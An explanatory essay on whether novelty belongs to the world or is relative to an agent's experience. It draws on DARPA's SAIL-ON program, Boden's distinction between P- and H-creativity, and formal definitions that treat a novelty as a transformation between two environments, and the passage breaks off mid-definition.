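# Is novelty a property of the world or relative to what an agent knows?

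## The question and where it came up

A machine can be new because nobody had built one before, or new to a person who has never seen one. It can even be new to someone who has walked past it every day for a year without knowing what it is. People rarely need to separate these senses of novelty in daily life. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) needed to from 2019 on, when a US military research program set out to test how well AI systems cope with changes that nobody prepared them for. Testing this requires deciding which changes count as novel, and the researchers in the program disagreed. Some treated novelty as a fact about the world, while others held that it exists only relative to what a particular system has met or knows.

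In a hypothetical simulation, three software agents carry parcels across a grid of grey and red squares, and every step burns one unit of fuel. One night the people who run the simulation change a single rule, so that a step onto a red square burns three units. The squares look the same as before, and the agents' fuel tanks are big enough that they never run dry.

- Agent A has a fuel gauge. It once trained in another copy of the simulation where red squares cost three units, and it remembers both prices.
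- Agent B also has a fuel gauge, but it has only ever worked under the old rule.
- Agent C has only worked under the old rule too, and it has no fuel gauge. Its sensors deliver exactly the same readings before and after the change. It keeps to its usual routes and burns more fuel.

For which of them is the new rule novel? One possible answer is all three, because the world's rules changed between yesterday and today, regardless of which agent is in it. If novelty depends on what each agent has experienced, the rule is old to A and new to B and C. If it depends on what each agent is in a position to notice, the rule is novel only for B. Each of these answers is plausible. The question gets harder if someone wipes A's memory, because A has still met the rule but will now mispredict its fuel gauge exactly as B does.

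Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) open *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* with puzzles of this kind. One is roughly agent C's situation, in which a change hurts an agent's performance but the agent can't directly perceive it. Is the change novel? In another, the world stays the same, but a random sensor error produces an input that puts the agent in an unexpected state. Is that novel? Given the decades of work and thousands of papers on detecting novelties, anomalies and the like, Boult and colleagues expected to find one consistent definition, but found a confusing set of variations.

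### Agents, environments and open worlds

An agent is any system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, requires only that an agent carry out actions that affect its environment over time, and notes that a remote-controlled drone would then qualify. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or act on, including the rules by which the environment changes. The price of a red square is therefore part of the environment for all three agents above, although none of them can see the price itself; A and B see a gauge move, and C sees nothing.

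Agents often observe only part of their environment. CartPole is a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Boult and colleagues describe the state of that world as including the strength of gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole. The agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. None of the four measures gravity, so gravity can change without the agent observing it directly. Unlike agent C, though, a CartPole agent could in principle work out from the way the pole falls that something has happened.

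Most AI research has dealt with closed worlds, where the designers know every concept relevant to the task in advance and can build for it. In an open world, things can appear or change in ways that neither the agent nor its designers provided for. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, give the example of a self-driving car that finds its bridge closed and has to discover the concept of a car ferry to cross the river. Langley describes a drone that flies well over the Amazon rainforest until an airborne spider's web tangles a rotor, a large bird attacks from above, or humidity starts to short out its camera controller.

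Researchers distinguish detection, which is noticing that something is novel, from accommodation, which is adjusting to perform well despite the novelty or with its help. Many add a step in between, characterization, which is working out what sort of novelty it is. Agent B detects the new fuel rule if it registers that its gauge is dropping too fast, and accommodates the rule by routing around the red squares. Accommodation doesn't always require detection. If a detour leads the car straight onto the ferry, it crosses the river without having detected anything. If there is only a road sign that suggests the ferry, the car has to recognize that it is dealing with something it doesn't know. Usage is a bit loose, and Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues also define accommodation more narrowly, as gaining knowledge about the novel thing and working it into the agent's own representations.

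### SAIL-ON and its definition

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, forced researchers to address this question with its program Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). In its announcement of 14 February 2019, DARPA (2019) noted that AI systems could beat the best humans at chess and Go but adapted badly to an adversary's surprise actions, fluctuating weather or unfamiliar terrain. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed in March and planned for 42 months of work in three phases. *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), an article from USC Viterbi, the engineering school of one of the participating universities, remarks that "there is no science of novelty" and dates the program's start to November 2019.

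SAIL-ON ended in 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) look back on it in *Introduction to open-world AI*. Ted Senator, who managed the program for DARPA, co-wrote the paper with three others. The paper lists three goals: to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty in open worlds, to create AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in those worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate the systems in several domains. DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, kept the two groups separate, and had the agents scored on a common set of metrics. The evaluation teams built novelties into Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, CartPole and the shooter game ViZDoom, and into image and activity recognition. The program sorted the possible changes into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and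 events.

An agent in one of these tests would play a series of games under familiar rules until a novelty appeared without warning. The DARPA call gives the example of a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. A player who has spent years in a home game with wild sevens is in agent A's position, and the definition needed to settle whether that player has faced any novelty.

DARPA's working definition was that novel situations violate implicit or explicit assumptions, but it described those assumptions in three different ways within two pages. In the background section, they are assumptions "about agents, the environment, or their interactions," and DARPA doesn't specify who holds them. In the program description, they are assumptions "in an agent's model of the external world." In the next paragraph, they are assumptions "about the world", meaning a specified domain such as chess.

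Whether the new fuel rule is a novelty for each of the three parcel carriers depends on where the assumptions are held. If they have to be in an agent's model, the rule violates one of B's assumptions but none of A's, because A knows that red squares can use three units of fuel. Agent C is harder to classify. It has no representation of fuel, so it holds no explicit assumption that the rule could violate. But if its route planner weights every square equally, one could fairly call that an implicit assumption, which the new rule makes false. Someone outside C has to attribute that assumption to it, since C has no information about what its planner takes for granted. If the assumptions are instead about the domain, all three agents face a novelty, including A, because the published rules of the parcel world set fuel use at one unit and the new rule sets it at three.

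Later papers kept the version that mentions the agent's model. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) repeats it when describing the program, and so does *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which presents a testbed based on Angry Birds. This version still leaves open whether novelty belongs to the world or to the agent, because a violation requires both a state of the world and an assumption that doesn't fit it. One can produce a novelty by changing the world without changing the agent's model, then remove it by training the agent on the new rule. Researchers can therefore read the phrase as describing a kind of change in the environment or a gap in the agent, depending on which half they stress.

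Gamage and colleagues list the program's definition alongside several alternatives, including an earlier one by Langley that defines novelty as transformations of elements in the environment. *OpenMIND*, a slide deck by the agent team of Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, includes both approaches under the heading "Formal Definition of Novelty". It opens with a joke, "I know it when I see it, because I haven't seen it before," which makes novelty depend on the agent's own past. It then gives a version credited to Langley, in which novelty consists of detectable, sudden, persistent changes to the agent's environment. The word "detectable" makes this version depend on the agent too, since B can detect the new fuel rule and C can't.

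DARPA's call explicitly aimed for an "accurate and accepted theory of novelty." The program produced several theories rather than one. The year after it closed, *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) still listed "varying and conflicting interpretations of novelty" among the reasons these systems are hard to evaluate.

### Three questions inside one

Some of this conflict is shallower than it looks, because the question "is it novel?" combines several decisions, and people who seem to disagree may be deciding different things.

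Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), who adapted SAIL-ON's ideas to simulated combat, write in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that something "is not novel in and of itself", only in comparison with something else. That seems right, and even the researchers who place novelty in the world are comparing today's environment with an earlier one. But Chadwick and colleagues name "experience, ground truth, or memory" as the things one might compare with, and seem to treat them as interchangeable, when they give different results. For the agent A whose memory somebody wiped, the three-unit rule is part of its experience but absent from its memory. The simulator's own record of its rules, which is presumably what ground truth would mean here, shows a change whatever A has experienced. In this report, "comparison set" means whatever something is compared with to decide whether it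 is novel.

A definition of novelty also needs some measure of difference, because no two moments are exactly alike and without a measure everything would be novel. Chadwick and colleagues imagine an agent whose world model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km and which meets one that flies 51 km. They say this is technically novel to the agent, but small variations are to be expected in the real world and they would prefer not to study them. Deciding which variations count as small is tricky. When they model novel missile ranges statistically, their "easy" level is a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km, so half of those missiles would fall within the range that the agent in their example already allows for. The same issue comes up in CartPole, where Boult and colleagues do not count a different starting position of the pole as novel, although the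 agent receives different numbers.

Finally, someone has to decide whether a change counts as novel. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, ask whose novelty designers are evaluating, "the agent's or ours?" In the main scenario of Chadwick and colleagues, an AI agent has to destroy an ammunition store protected by two missile launchers. The range of the missiles then increases, but the agent doesn't recognize that anything has changed and keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down. The change is an obvious novelty to the people watching, but not to the agent. In SAIL-ON, the official decision belonged to the evaluators, who knew when they had introduced a change. Even so, Musliner and colleagues list among their lessons the question "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" An unplanned fault in the simulator can break an agent's expectations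 as thoroughly as a planned change, and the agent has no access to the evaluators' intentions.

These decisions are largely independent. An evaluator with a complete log of A's training can establish that A has encountered the three-unit rule without consulting A, so an outsider can judge what is new relative to one agent's past. Two researchers can also agree to compare a missile with an agent's beliefs and still differ over whether one extra kilometer is enough to make it novel.

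Most of the dispute over whether novelty belongs to the world or depends on the agent is about the comparison set, and two answers dominate. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) treat novelty as a difference between two environments, which exists whatever any given agent has experienced or knows. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues treat novelty as a relation between an environment and an agent, in which something is novel for an agent when the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. The two views don't belong to hostile camps, since Eric Kildebeck of the University of Texas at Dallas co-authored the main statements of both.

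## New to a person and new in history

In 1990, almost three decades before SAIL-ON began, Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex distinguished between being new to a person and being new in history, which people tend to confuse when they call something new. Her subject was creativity, so she dealt with ideas that people come up with rather than changes that they encounter. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote the line about four centuries ago. Boden thinks anyone hearing the girl would still have to call the remark imaginative, unless they had coaxed her towards it, for instance by mentioning knitting.

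A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is surprising, valuable and new to the person who comes up with it, no matter how many people have had it before. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is one that, "so far as we know", nobody else has had before. The girl's comparison is P-creative but not H-creative. Shakespeare's is both, unless he took it from someone else. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, points out that he borrowed many of his plots and could have taken the image from an earlier writer such as Petrarch.

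An idea that no one has had before must be new to the person who has it, which is why Boden calls H-creativity a special case of P-creativity. But an idea can be new to a person without being new in history. In an example from Nanay's *An experiential account of creativity*, Bill has an idea on Monday and Jane independently has the same idea on Tuesday. Jane's idea is just as P-creative as Bill's, but only Bill's can be H-creative.

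It's not always obvious when somebody "has" an idea. When Kepler first thought of elliptical orbits, he dismissed them as "a cartload of dung", and only later saw their importance. Copernicus had thought of them earlier but never accepted them. In *Thinking the Impossible*, a chapter of her book *The Creative Mind*, Boden therefore offers an alternative definition, which requires the person to recognize the idea's significance as well. Kepler's idea was H-creative under this definition, but not if merely having the idea is enough, because Copernicus had it first. Boden finds both definitions defensible and doesn't think the choice matters greatly. People who test AI agents face a similar choice when an agent's sensors register a change but the agent does nothing with the information.

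### Why Boden starts with the individual

Boden wants to know how minds produce ideas. When someone has an idea that is new to them, a psychologist has to explain how they came up with it, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether someone else had the idea earlier. She compares this to tennis, where one has to understand how an ordinary person plays on the municipal courts before one can understand how Wimbledon champions play.

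Boden's best case is Alan Turing, who applied for a fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, in 1934 with a dissertation that refined a known theorem in statistics. The referees noticed that a distinguished Scandinavian mathematician had just published the same refinement. Turing couldn't have known, because the other paper came out at about the time he submitted his own. King's gave him the fellowship anyway, and the fellows counted it in his favor that a distinguished mathematician had found the result important. Boden thinks they were right, because a college gives a fellowship to someone it expects to keep producing P-creative ideas, some of which may turn out to be H-creative too.

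If the Scandinavian had not reached the result first, Turing's work would have been H-creative, even though nothing in Turing's head or dissertation would have been different. No theory of how minds work could explain why the same work would be H-creative in one case and not the other, so the historical notion is a poor starting point for psychology.

The psychological notion need not be basic for every purpose. Livingston, in *Explicating 'creativity'*, cites the long quarrel between Newton, Leibniz and their followers over who invented the calculus. Proving that both men were equally original would not have settled it, because the parties wanted to know who came first. Livingston takes his terms from the sociologist Robert Merton, who called being first "priority" and making a discovery independently "originality". Merton conjectured that science rewards priority to encourage people to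 make discoveries and publish them. A patent examiner and a psychologist can correctly judge the same invention against different comparison sets.

Other philosophers have drawn distinctions that resemble Boden's. Nanay reports that Ian Jarvie distinguishes subjective creativity, which belongs to persons or their minds, from objective creativity, which belongs to the works they create. Fred D'Agostino assigns subjective creativity to acts and inter-subjective creativity to artifacts. Subjective and objective correspond only loosely to Boden's P and H, because Boden starts with ideas in both cases and varies what she compares them with, while Jarvie and D'Agostino vary what sort of thing is creative. Jarvie also finds subjective creativity "of no interest" in itself, though it is what Boden most wants to explain.

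In Nanay's version of the distinction, a mental process is creative when it isn't mechanical, and a product is original when it isn't derivative. If the answer to a school math problem is a whole number between 1 and 999, a pupil can try every number in turn or find a clever shortcut. Finding the shortcut is creative even though the whole class gets the same answer. A mechanical search can also occasionally lead to an original discovery.

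Nanay also requires that the person experience the idea as something they had not taken to be possible before, and that this experience be accurate. Someone who had the idea years ago and forgot it will wrongly feel that it's new. Under this condition, if parcel carrier A's memory were wiped, the three-unit fuel rule would seem new to A but would not be new to it.

### New as far as anyone knows

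H-creativity is also relative, though it can look absolute. It depends on what other people have thought, and nobody has a full record of that. Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, for example, sat for decades in an obscure botanical journal and the archives of an Austrian monastery. As Boden observes, lost manuscripts keep turning up, so any judgment that an idea is H-creative is provisional.

Some claims that an idea is new in history are safer than others. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, and Boden thinks his claim to be first is reasonably secure. Nineteenth-century chemists knew how much they stood to gain by being first, so an unknown predecessor would have to be someone like a Trappist monk with no worldly ambition. Boden's conclusion rests on these incentives, since nobody has searched every notebook. It is also somewhat less secure than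 it seems, because another chemist, Archibald Couper, came up with Kekulé's earlier idea of carbon chains at the same time as he did.

The phrase "so far as we know" could be part of the definition of H-creativity or only a warning that our verdicts may be wrong. If an old manuscript surfaces tomorrow containing an idea we had classed as H-creative, the first reading implies that the idea stops being H-creative, because H-creativity is relative to the evidence available at the time. On the second reading, the idea never was H-creative. The second reading seems better. *Thinking the Impossible* requires that no one has ever had the idea before, and calls only the classification provisional. The first reading also has the silly result that a library fire could make an unoriginal idea H-creative by burning the only proof that somebody had it earlier.

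Chess players define a novelty as a move that nobody has played before in a recorded game. If two people played it in a café in 1920 and didn't write it down, it is still a novelty today. If they did write it down, its status depends on whether an unpublished score sheet counts as a record. The player who first plays a novelty in a recorded game may have spent months preparing it at home, in which case it is new only to the opponent. A player who independently finds a move that has been in the databases for years has, like Boden's twelve-year-old, found something that is new to them but not new in history.

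The historical record used for comparison can also be limited to one society. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) notes that the same creative behavior could be only P-creative in one society and H-creative in another. Livingston suspects that restricting the record to one culture is a practical shortcut, not a defensible position. His evidence is that art historians change their assessment of modernist Western works when they trace seemingly new features to Asian or African sources. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an artist who borrowed a feature didn't come up with it independently, and that alone is enough to lower the assessment. Showing that the right comparison is with all of human history would require a case where historians mark down a work because of a precedent the artist could never have encountered.

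Livingston argues that the psychological notion has its own problems of evidence. People copy things without realizing it, and ruling out an unconscious influence can be as hard as ruling out an unknown predecessor. Influence may be easier to rule out for software agents with complete training logs, since no comparable record exists for a person.

### What the rules already allowed

So far, an idea has counted as new if it had not occurred before to a particular person, or to anyone. Boden also draws a distinction based on rules. In her example, somebody says that thirty-three blind purple-spotted giant hedgehogs are living in the Tower of London. Probably nobody had said this before, but any competent English speaker could have, because the sentence follows from ordinary vocabulary and grammar. Boden calls this first-time novelty. An idea is radically original only when the generative rules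 behind familiar ideas can't describe or produce it.

Boden's standard example of radical originality is the benzene ring. If the rules of chemistry require carbon atoms to form open strings, no amount of work within those rules will lead to a ring. Kekulé had to change the rule. This kind of impossibility is relative to a stated set of rules, so Boden accepts that anyone who calls an idea creative in this sense has to identify the principles that made it impossible.

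The two distinctions are independent. The hedgehog sentence is new in history but not radically original. A small child who has a thought she could not have had before has done something radical relative to her own mind, even if every adult already has the same thought.

Rules can describe an idea or produce it, which is why the definition mentions both. For example, in the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, the *n*th number is *n* squared, and it is also the sum of the first *n* odd numbers (1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on). The two rules describe the same series but produce it by different procedures, so someone who adds better than they multiply will do better with the odd numbers. Someone who had only memorized the seven numbers couldn't go on to 64, even though 64 was always in the series.

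In *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, Alan Bundy (1994) attacks Boden's distinction with a case from mathematics. Larry Wos and coworkers at Argonne National Laboratory used automated theorem provers to settle open conjectures, sometimes generating millions of intermediate formulas. Each proof followed from existing axioms by existing rules of inference, so on Boden's account it was mere novelty. But many celebrated human proofs also do no more than combine the inference rules of an existing theory, so Boden's test would class them as mere novelty too.

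Bundy also objects that changing the rules is not enough to make an idea creative. Anyone can delete an axiom from group theory, and the result is usually of no interest. He suggests that complexity has to count too, so that an idea generated within the rules can be creative if it comes from a little-explored part of a large space of possibilities.

Boden later conceded much of this. She defended the difference between working within a set of rules and altering some of them, but accepted that there is no clear line between the two, because any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that weren't possible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also held that most of what H-creative artists and scientists do is exploration within existing rules, and that it deserves respect. The distinction is still useful for saying what something is new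 relative to, but it is a poor measure of how new that thing is.

### First of what kind?

No two events are exactly alike, so a definition of novelty might require that something be the first of its kind. Such a definition has to specify which kinds are relevant, because nearly anything is the first of some kind. Livingston illustrates this with Erich Segal's *Love Story*, a 1970 novel that he offers as an example of hackneyed popular fiction. It was still the first best-selling romance by a classics professor at Yale.

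Livingston uses the high jump as an example. In 1961 Valeriy Brumel became the first person to clear 2.23 meters, using the familiar straddle technique. Richard Fosbury developed a new technique in which he turned his back to the bar just before takeoff, and he won Olympic gold with it in 1968. Debbie Brill, a Canadian, independently developed a similar jump about two years after Fosbury did, before his became famous. Livingston thinks it obvious that Fosbury and Brill were creative and that Brumel was not. All three wanted to clear the highest bar they could within the rules, but only Fosbury and Brill found a new way to do it.

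Livingston therefore defines novelty in two senses. An action is novel in the sense of priority if no one has used a certain means to do that kind of thing before. It is novel in the sense of originality if the person has never used that means to do it before and didn't rely on knowing that someone else had. Fosbury has both, Brill has only originality, and Brumel has neither in technique. If Brill had heard of Fosbury's jump, forgotten it, and then rediscovered it through unconscious memory, Livingston would deny her originality too.

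The philosopher Berys Gaut objects that people can also be creative in inventing new goals, for example by being the first to value friendship for its own sake. Livingston replies that merely adopting a new goal achieves nothing until someone finds a way to realize it. His reply is plausible for creative achievements, which are his topic, but it doesn't show that the goal wasn't new.

A more general difficulty is that "means" is as flexible as "kind". Suppose Brumel ran up to the bar slightly faster than anyone had before. This could count as a new means or as the old straddle done faster. Requiring that the difference matter to the goal excludes *Love Story*, since the author's job at Yale isn't a way of writing a romance, but it doesn't exclude the faster run-up, which plausibly helps a jumper get higher. One still has to decide how big a difference in technique must be to count as a new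 means, which is the same problem Chadwick and colleagues had with their missiles.

Another way to choose the kind is to use Boden's rules. On her approach, Brumel explored the straddle and Fosbury broke with it. This gives the right answer here, but Bundy's objection applies again, because a first proof of a hard conjecture can follow the old rules entirely and still be new in a way that mathematicians care about. A stated goal or set of rules narrows the choice of kind a lot, but somebody still has to make that choice.

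### Two formal versions

Wiggins set out to make Boden's account precise enough to reason with. He defines novelty as the property an artifact has when no "like or identical" artifact existed before in the context where it was produced. The definition correctly identifies two things that need specifying, the comparison set and the measure of difference, but the words "context" and "like" leave both open. A later paper on generating novel test environments cites his framework.

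His formal work goes into the space of possibilities. He starts with a universe *U* that contains every possible concept, including an empty one. A set of rules *R* determines which concepts belong to a given domain, such as harmonizations in the style of Bach. The conceptual space is then

*C* = {*c* ∈ *U* : *c* satisfies *R*}.

A separate set of rules, *T*, describes how a particular creator searches. *T* takes a list of concepts and returns a new list. Applying it repeatedly, starting from the empty concept, gives everything this creator could ever reach. A third set, *E*, evaluates the results.

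Wiggins separates *R* from *T* because Boden had not clearly distinguished them. An expert organist who can harmonize a chorale at sight and a struggling beginner work under the same *R* but use very different *T*s. A concept can therefore be new in at least three ways. It can lie in *C* and be reachable, though nobody has reached it yet. It can lie in *C* but be out of reach for a particular creator's *T*, as 64 is for the person who memorized seven squares. Or it can lie outside *C*, in which case no technique can make it a legitimate member of the domain until someone changes *R*.

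The formalism also reveals a weakness in Boden's ranking of ideas. Changing *R* might add only one dull concept to *C*, while a search that leaves *R* alone might find something brilliant that everybody else missed. Wiggins concludes that breaking the rules isn't automatically a greater achievement than exploring within them. He also shows, following Bundy, that changing the rules can be treated as a search through possible rule sets, so transformation at one level is exploration at the level above.

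Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, instead use a branch of mathematics that studies what a learner can work out from a stream of examples. In their illustration, a customer in a record shop wants the assistant to understand a genre called "grey music". She never defines it but names one song after another, starting with "Le Freak" by Chic, and the assistant may revise his idea of the genre after each song.

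The songs the assistant has heard so far form a finite sequence σ, which is its experience. The inspiring set *I*<sub>σ</sub> contains the same songs without order or repetition. The assistant is a function *M* that takes a sequence and returns a hypothesis, which is a program that picks out a set of songs. A song α is novel exactly when α ∉ *I*<sub>σ</sub>. It is transformative when hearing it changes the hypothesis, so that *M*(σ) ≠ *M*(σ followed by α). Espírito Santo and colleagues conclude that novelty is "not intrinsic to an artefact", because it depends on the experience of whoever encounters it.

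They then prove three results about how the two properties relate:

- A novel song need not be transformative. A stubborn assistant who gives the same answer whatever he hears will never change his mind, although there is always some song he hasn't heard.
- A transformative song need not be novel. If the assistant's hypothesis depends only on how many songs he has heard, playing "Le Freak" twice will change it.
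- If the assistant ignores order and repetition, only a novel song can be transformative. A repeated song leaves the inspiring set as it was, so his hypothesis stays the same too.

These are toy learners, but the results bear on any test that infers novelty from an agent's reaction. If an evaluator counts something as new only when the agent revises its model, an agent that never revises will never face novelty, and one that revises too readily will face it constantly, even when it sees the same thing twice. The definition doesn't refer to what the assistant remembers or concludes. If he forgets "Le Freak", it still isn't novel to him, because it's still in σ.

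Espírito Santo and colleagues' definition is clear, but it drops the word "like" from the 2006 definition, so only an exact match counts as old. A recording of "Le Freak" with one note changed would be as novel as a new symphony. They call their notion reductionist, and it leaves others to define how difference is measured.

### From ideas to situations

A learner meets the songs in the record shop rather than inventing them, so the same comparisons work for situations too. One can compare a situation with what a single agent has met, with what anyone has on record, or with what a set of rules allows. The problem of choosing the relevant kind also remains, since every morning in the parcel simulation is the first of some kind. An agent's task can help with that choice, as getting over the bar did with the high jumpers.

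Boden treats H-creativity as a special case of P-creativity, since an idea that is new in history is also new to its author. Similarly, a situation that nobody has ever met is new to whoever meets it first. But a change in the world can produce a situation that an agent already knows. The three-unit fuel rule is new to the simulation but old to A. An H-creative idea can't be old to its author, so it is risky to treat "new in the world" as another name for H-creativity.

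Some parts of the creativity literature don't apply to situations. Boden requires creative ideas to be valuable, but a rise in the price of red squares doesn't have to be valuable to anyone. Livingston's requirement of independence also serves no purpose here, because an agent doesn't deserve credit for a situation it happens to be in. A bigger difference is that an agent can be in a new situation without being aware of what is new. Kepler misjudged his ellipses, but he knew he had thought of them, while Agent C gets no sign of the new fuel rule. When "new to the agent" describes a situation, it therefore has to be divided into what the agent has been through and what it could have noticed.

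Finally, the environment works by rules, and the agent's model of it has rules too. In a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Bundy uses rugby to distinguish a clever new play within the laws of the game from a change that the governing board makes to those laws. A player can be equally unprepared for either. Someone who wants to locate novelty in the environment has to decide whether both count as changes to it, or only the new law.

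## Novelty as a difference between two environments

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) treats all other agents, including their goals and habits, as part of the environment of the agent under study. On that view, an opponent's new play changes a rugby player's environment just as a new law does.

Langley wrote the paper as SAIL-ON was starting. He argued that research on open worlds needs a theory of how environments can change, and that such a theory first needs a way to describe an environment. He didn't propose a formalism, but he sketched a description with four parts, each of which can change:

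- The setting is the space in which things happen, including quantities such as salinity or wind that vary across it. A change might enlarge the space or reverse a current.
- Structures are the objects in the world and the categories they belong to, as well as the beliefs of other agents. A change might add a species or turn an ally into an enemy.
- Processes are the ways things change over time, from chemical reactions to an agent turning its wheels or perceiving an object. A change might add hailstorms or create a blind spot.
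- Constraints are natural laws and the goals and social norms of other agents. A change might alter the temperature at which a reaction starts or the rules of a race.

Langley keeps this description separate from the agent's own model of the world, which may use a different notation. An outsider can therefore state what changed without examining the agent's model. But his statement of the learning problem does refer to the agent, because it requires that the changes make the agent perform worse. Repainting the landscape changes the environment, for example, but may not affect how well a robot collects objects.

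### Two environments and an agent

Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, supply a formalism. They describe an environment as a list of seven items:

σ = (*S*, *A*, *O*, *Ag*, *Tu*, γ, ω)

The first four are the possible states, actions, observations and agents, and *Tu* determines which agent acts in each state. The transition function γ gives the probability that an action by a given agent turns one state into another. The observation function ω gives the probability that a given agent receives a given observation in a given state.

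A novelty, or environment transformation, is then a triple (σ, σ<sub>M</sub>, α), where σ is the original environment, σ<sub>M</sub> is a modified one, and α is an agent that can act in either. The two environments must have different transition functions, or their observation functions must sometimes give α different observations. The triple does not include what α has encountered, remembers or believes, or its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

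In the parcel simulation, σ is the world where a red square uses one unit of fuel and σ<sub>M</sub> is the world where it uses three. The fuel in the tank is part of the state, so the transition functions differ, and the new rule is a novelty whether α is A, B or C. Neither A's earlier training nor wiping its memory changes this. Removing B's fuel gauge would also be a novelty for B, because the observation function would change even if the grid and its rules stayed the same.

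Dannenhauer and colleagues introduce the triple as two environments that "produce different experiences for an agent", but agent C gets the same readings in both. C still faces a novelty on their account, because a different transition function is enough to meet their formal condition, and they later describe changes that an agent's sensors can't detect as novelties that are hard to learn about. An agent's "experiences" therefore have to include things that happen to it without its noticing.

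The rugby opponents are harder to place here than in Langley's scheme. Environments in this formalism refer to agents but not to their policies, so if the opponents switch to a new play, σ doesn't change unless the modeler built the opponents' habits into γ. However, SAIL-ON's final list of novelty types includes such cases, and Holder and colleagues illustrate one of them with a chess opponent who uses a new opening.

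### Rules and scenarios

Molineaux and colleagues develop a more detailed framework that divides an environment into a domain and a scenario generator. The domain contains the dynamics, meaning the actions, events and processes that change things. The scenario generator contains the performance measure and draws each episode's starting state from probability distributions. A change to the dynamics is an R-transformation, and a change to the scenario generator is a T-transformation (the letters come from Wiggins's sets of rules). In chess, a new way for the rook to move would be an R-transformation. Swapping the starting positions of the rooks and bishops, or scoring the game in a new way, would be a T-transformation.

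They define 30 R-transformations, such as adding an action, removing a precondition or changing how often an event happens. A sequence of transformations can also combine the two kinds. In their version of CartPole, one such sequence gives each agent 100 units of force. Every push uses some of it, and an agent without enough left can't push. The new precondition and the new effect of pushing are changes to the dynamics, while the starting value of 100 comes from the scenario generator.

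Whether a change is an R- or a T-transformation can depend on the simulation's code. Suppose the parcel simulation has a rule that every step uses one unit of fuel. Increasing the fuel used on red squares then requires changing the effects of moving, which is an R-transformation. But if the simulation looks up the amount of fuel for each square, and a generator sets those amounts at the start of each episode, the same change is a T-transformation.

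Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this sort. A change has sometimes moved from one of SAIL-ON's eight types to another because people chose to describe the environment differently. An agent that has learned its own description of the world might also classify a change differently from a human observer. The change is still in the environment, but its type depends partly on how the environment is described.

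### Comparing agents on the same novelty

The main argument for leaving an agent's past out of the definition is about testing. Dannenhauer and colleagues and Molineaux and colleagues give it in nearly the same words. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators want to compare how well different agents cope with the same novelty.
2. If novelty depends on an agent's experience, two agents face the same novelty only when they have had the same experience.
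3. Agents from different teams almost never have had the same experience.
4. So if novelty depends on experience, evaluators can almost never make the comparison they want.
5. The difference between two environments is the same whatever any agent has experienced.
6. So evaluators should define novelty as a difference between environments.

A similar argument applies to definitions based on knowledge, because a planning program and a neural network may store knowledge in forms that are hard to compare.

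The weak step is the claim that two agents need the same past to face the same novelty. A teacher can set two students the same exam question even if one of them has seen it before. Likewise, an evaluator can put A and B through the same change in fuel prices and separately record that A has trained on it. The argument shows that evaluators need a description of the change that doesn't mention any agent's past, but not that they have to call the change "novelty".

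In NovelGym, Goel and colleagues distinguish a change to the environment from a novelty. They also write a change as a function from an environment *E* to a modified environment *E*′, but they say only that it "may" introduce novelties for some agents, depending on what those agents know, perceive and represent. For example, if a transformation flips the layout of a grid, the change is novel to an agent that relies on a fixed layout to find its way, but it may not be to one that scans its surroundings with lasers.

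Comparing agents on the same change can also mislead. Agent A already knows both fuel prices and would probably recover at once, so an evaluator who considered only the change might mistake A's prior knowledge for an ability to adapt. Dannenhauer and colleagues accept that definitions based on experience are valid and help testers find out how prepared an agent is. They attribute the two uses of the word "novelty" to history and language. Their position is therefore closer to a choice of vocabulary for testers than to a claim that experience-based definitions are wrong.

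*Benchmarking World-model Learning* proposes WorldTest, a protocol in which an agent first explores an environment without rewards and then takes a scored test in a different but related one. The protocol makes no assumptions about how the agent represents what it has learned, so very different systems can take the same test. Exploration also gives every agent access to the same starting environment, but it can't erase what they learned earlier.

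### Relevance, noticeability and controllability

Many differences between environments would be useless as tests. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention an unobservable event that immediately destroys the agent, so the agent can't respond or learn anything it could use later. They call a transformation learnable if it passes three filters.

The filters use trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of actions an agent has taken and observations it has received. A policy π takes the trajectory so far and returns the next action. The expected performance of a policy, EPP(π, *s*, α, σ), is the average score agent α would get by following π from starting state *s* in environment σ.

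A transformation is relevant if it affects performance. For some policy π and some starting state *s*,

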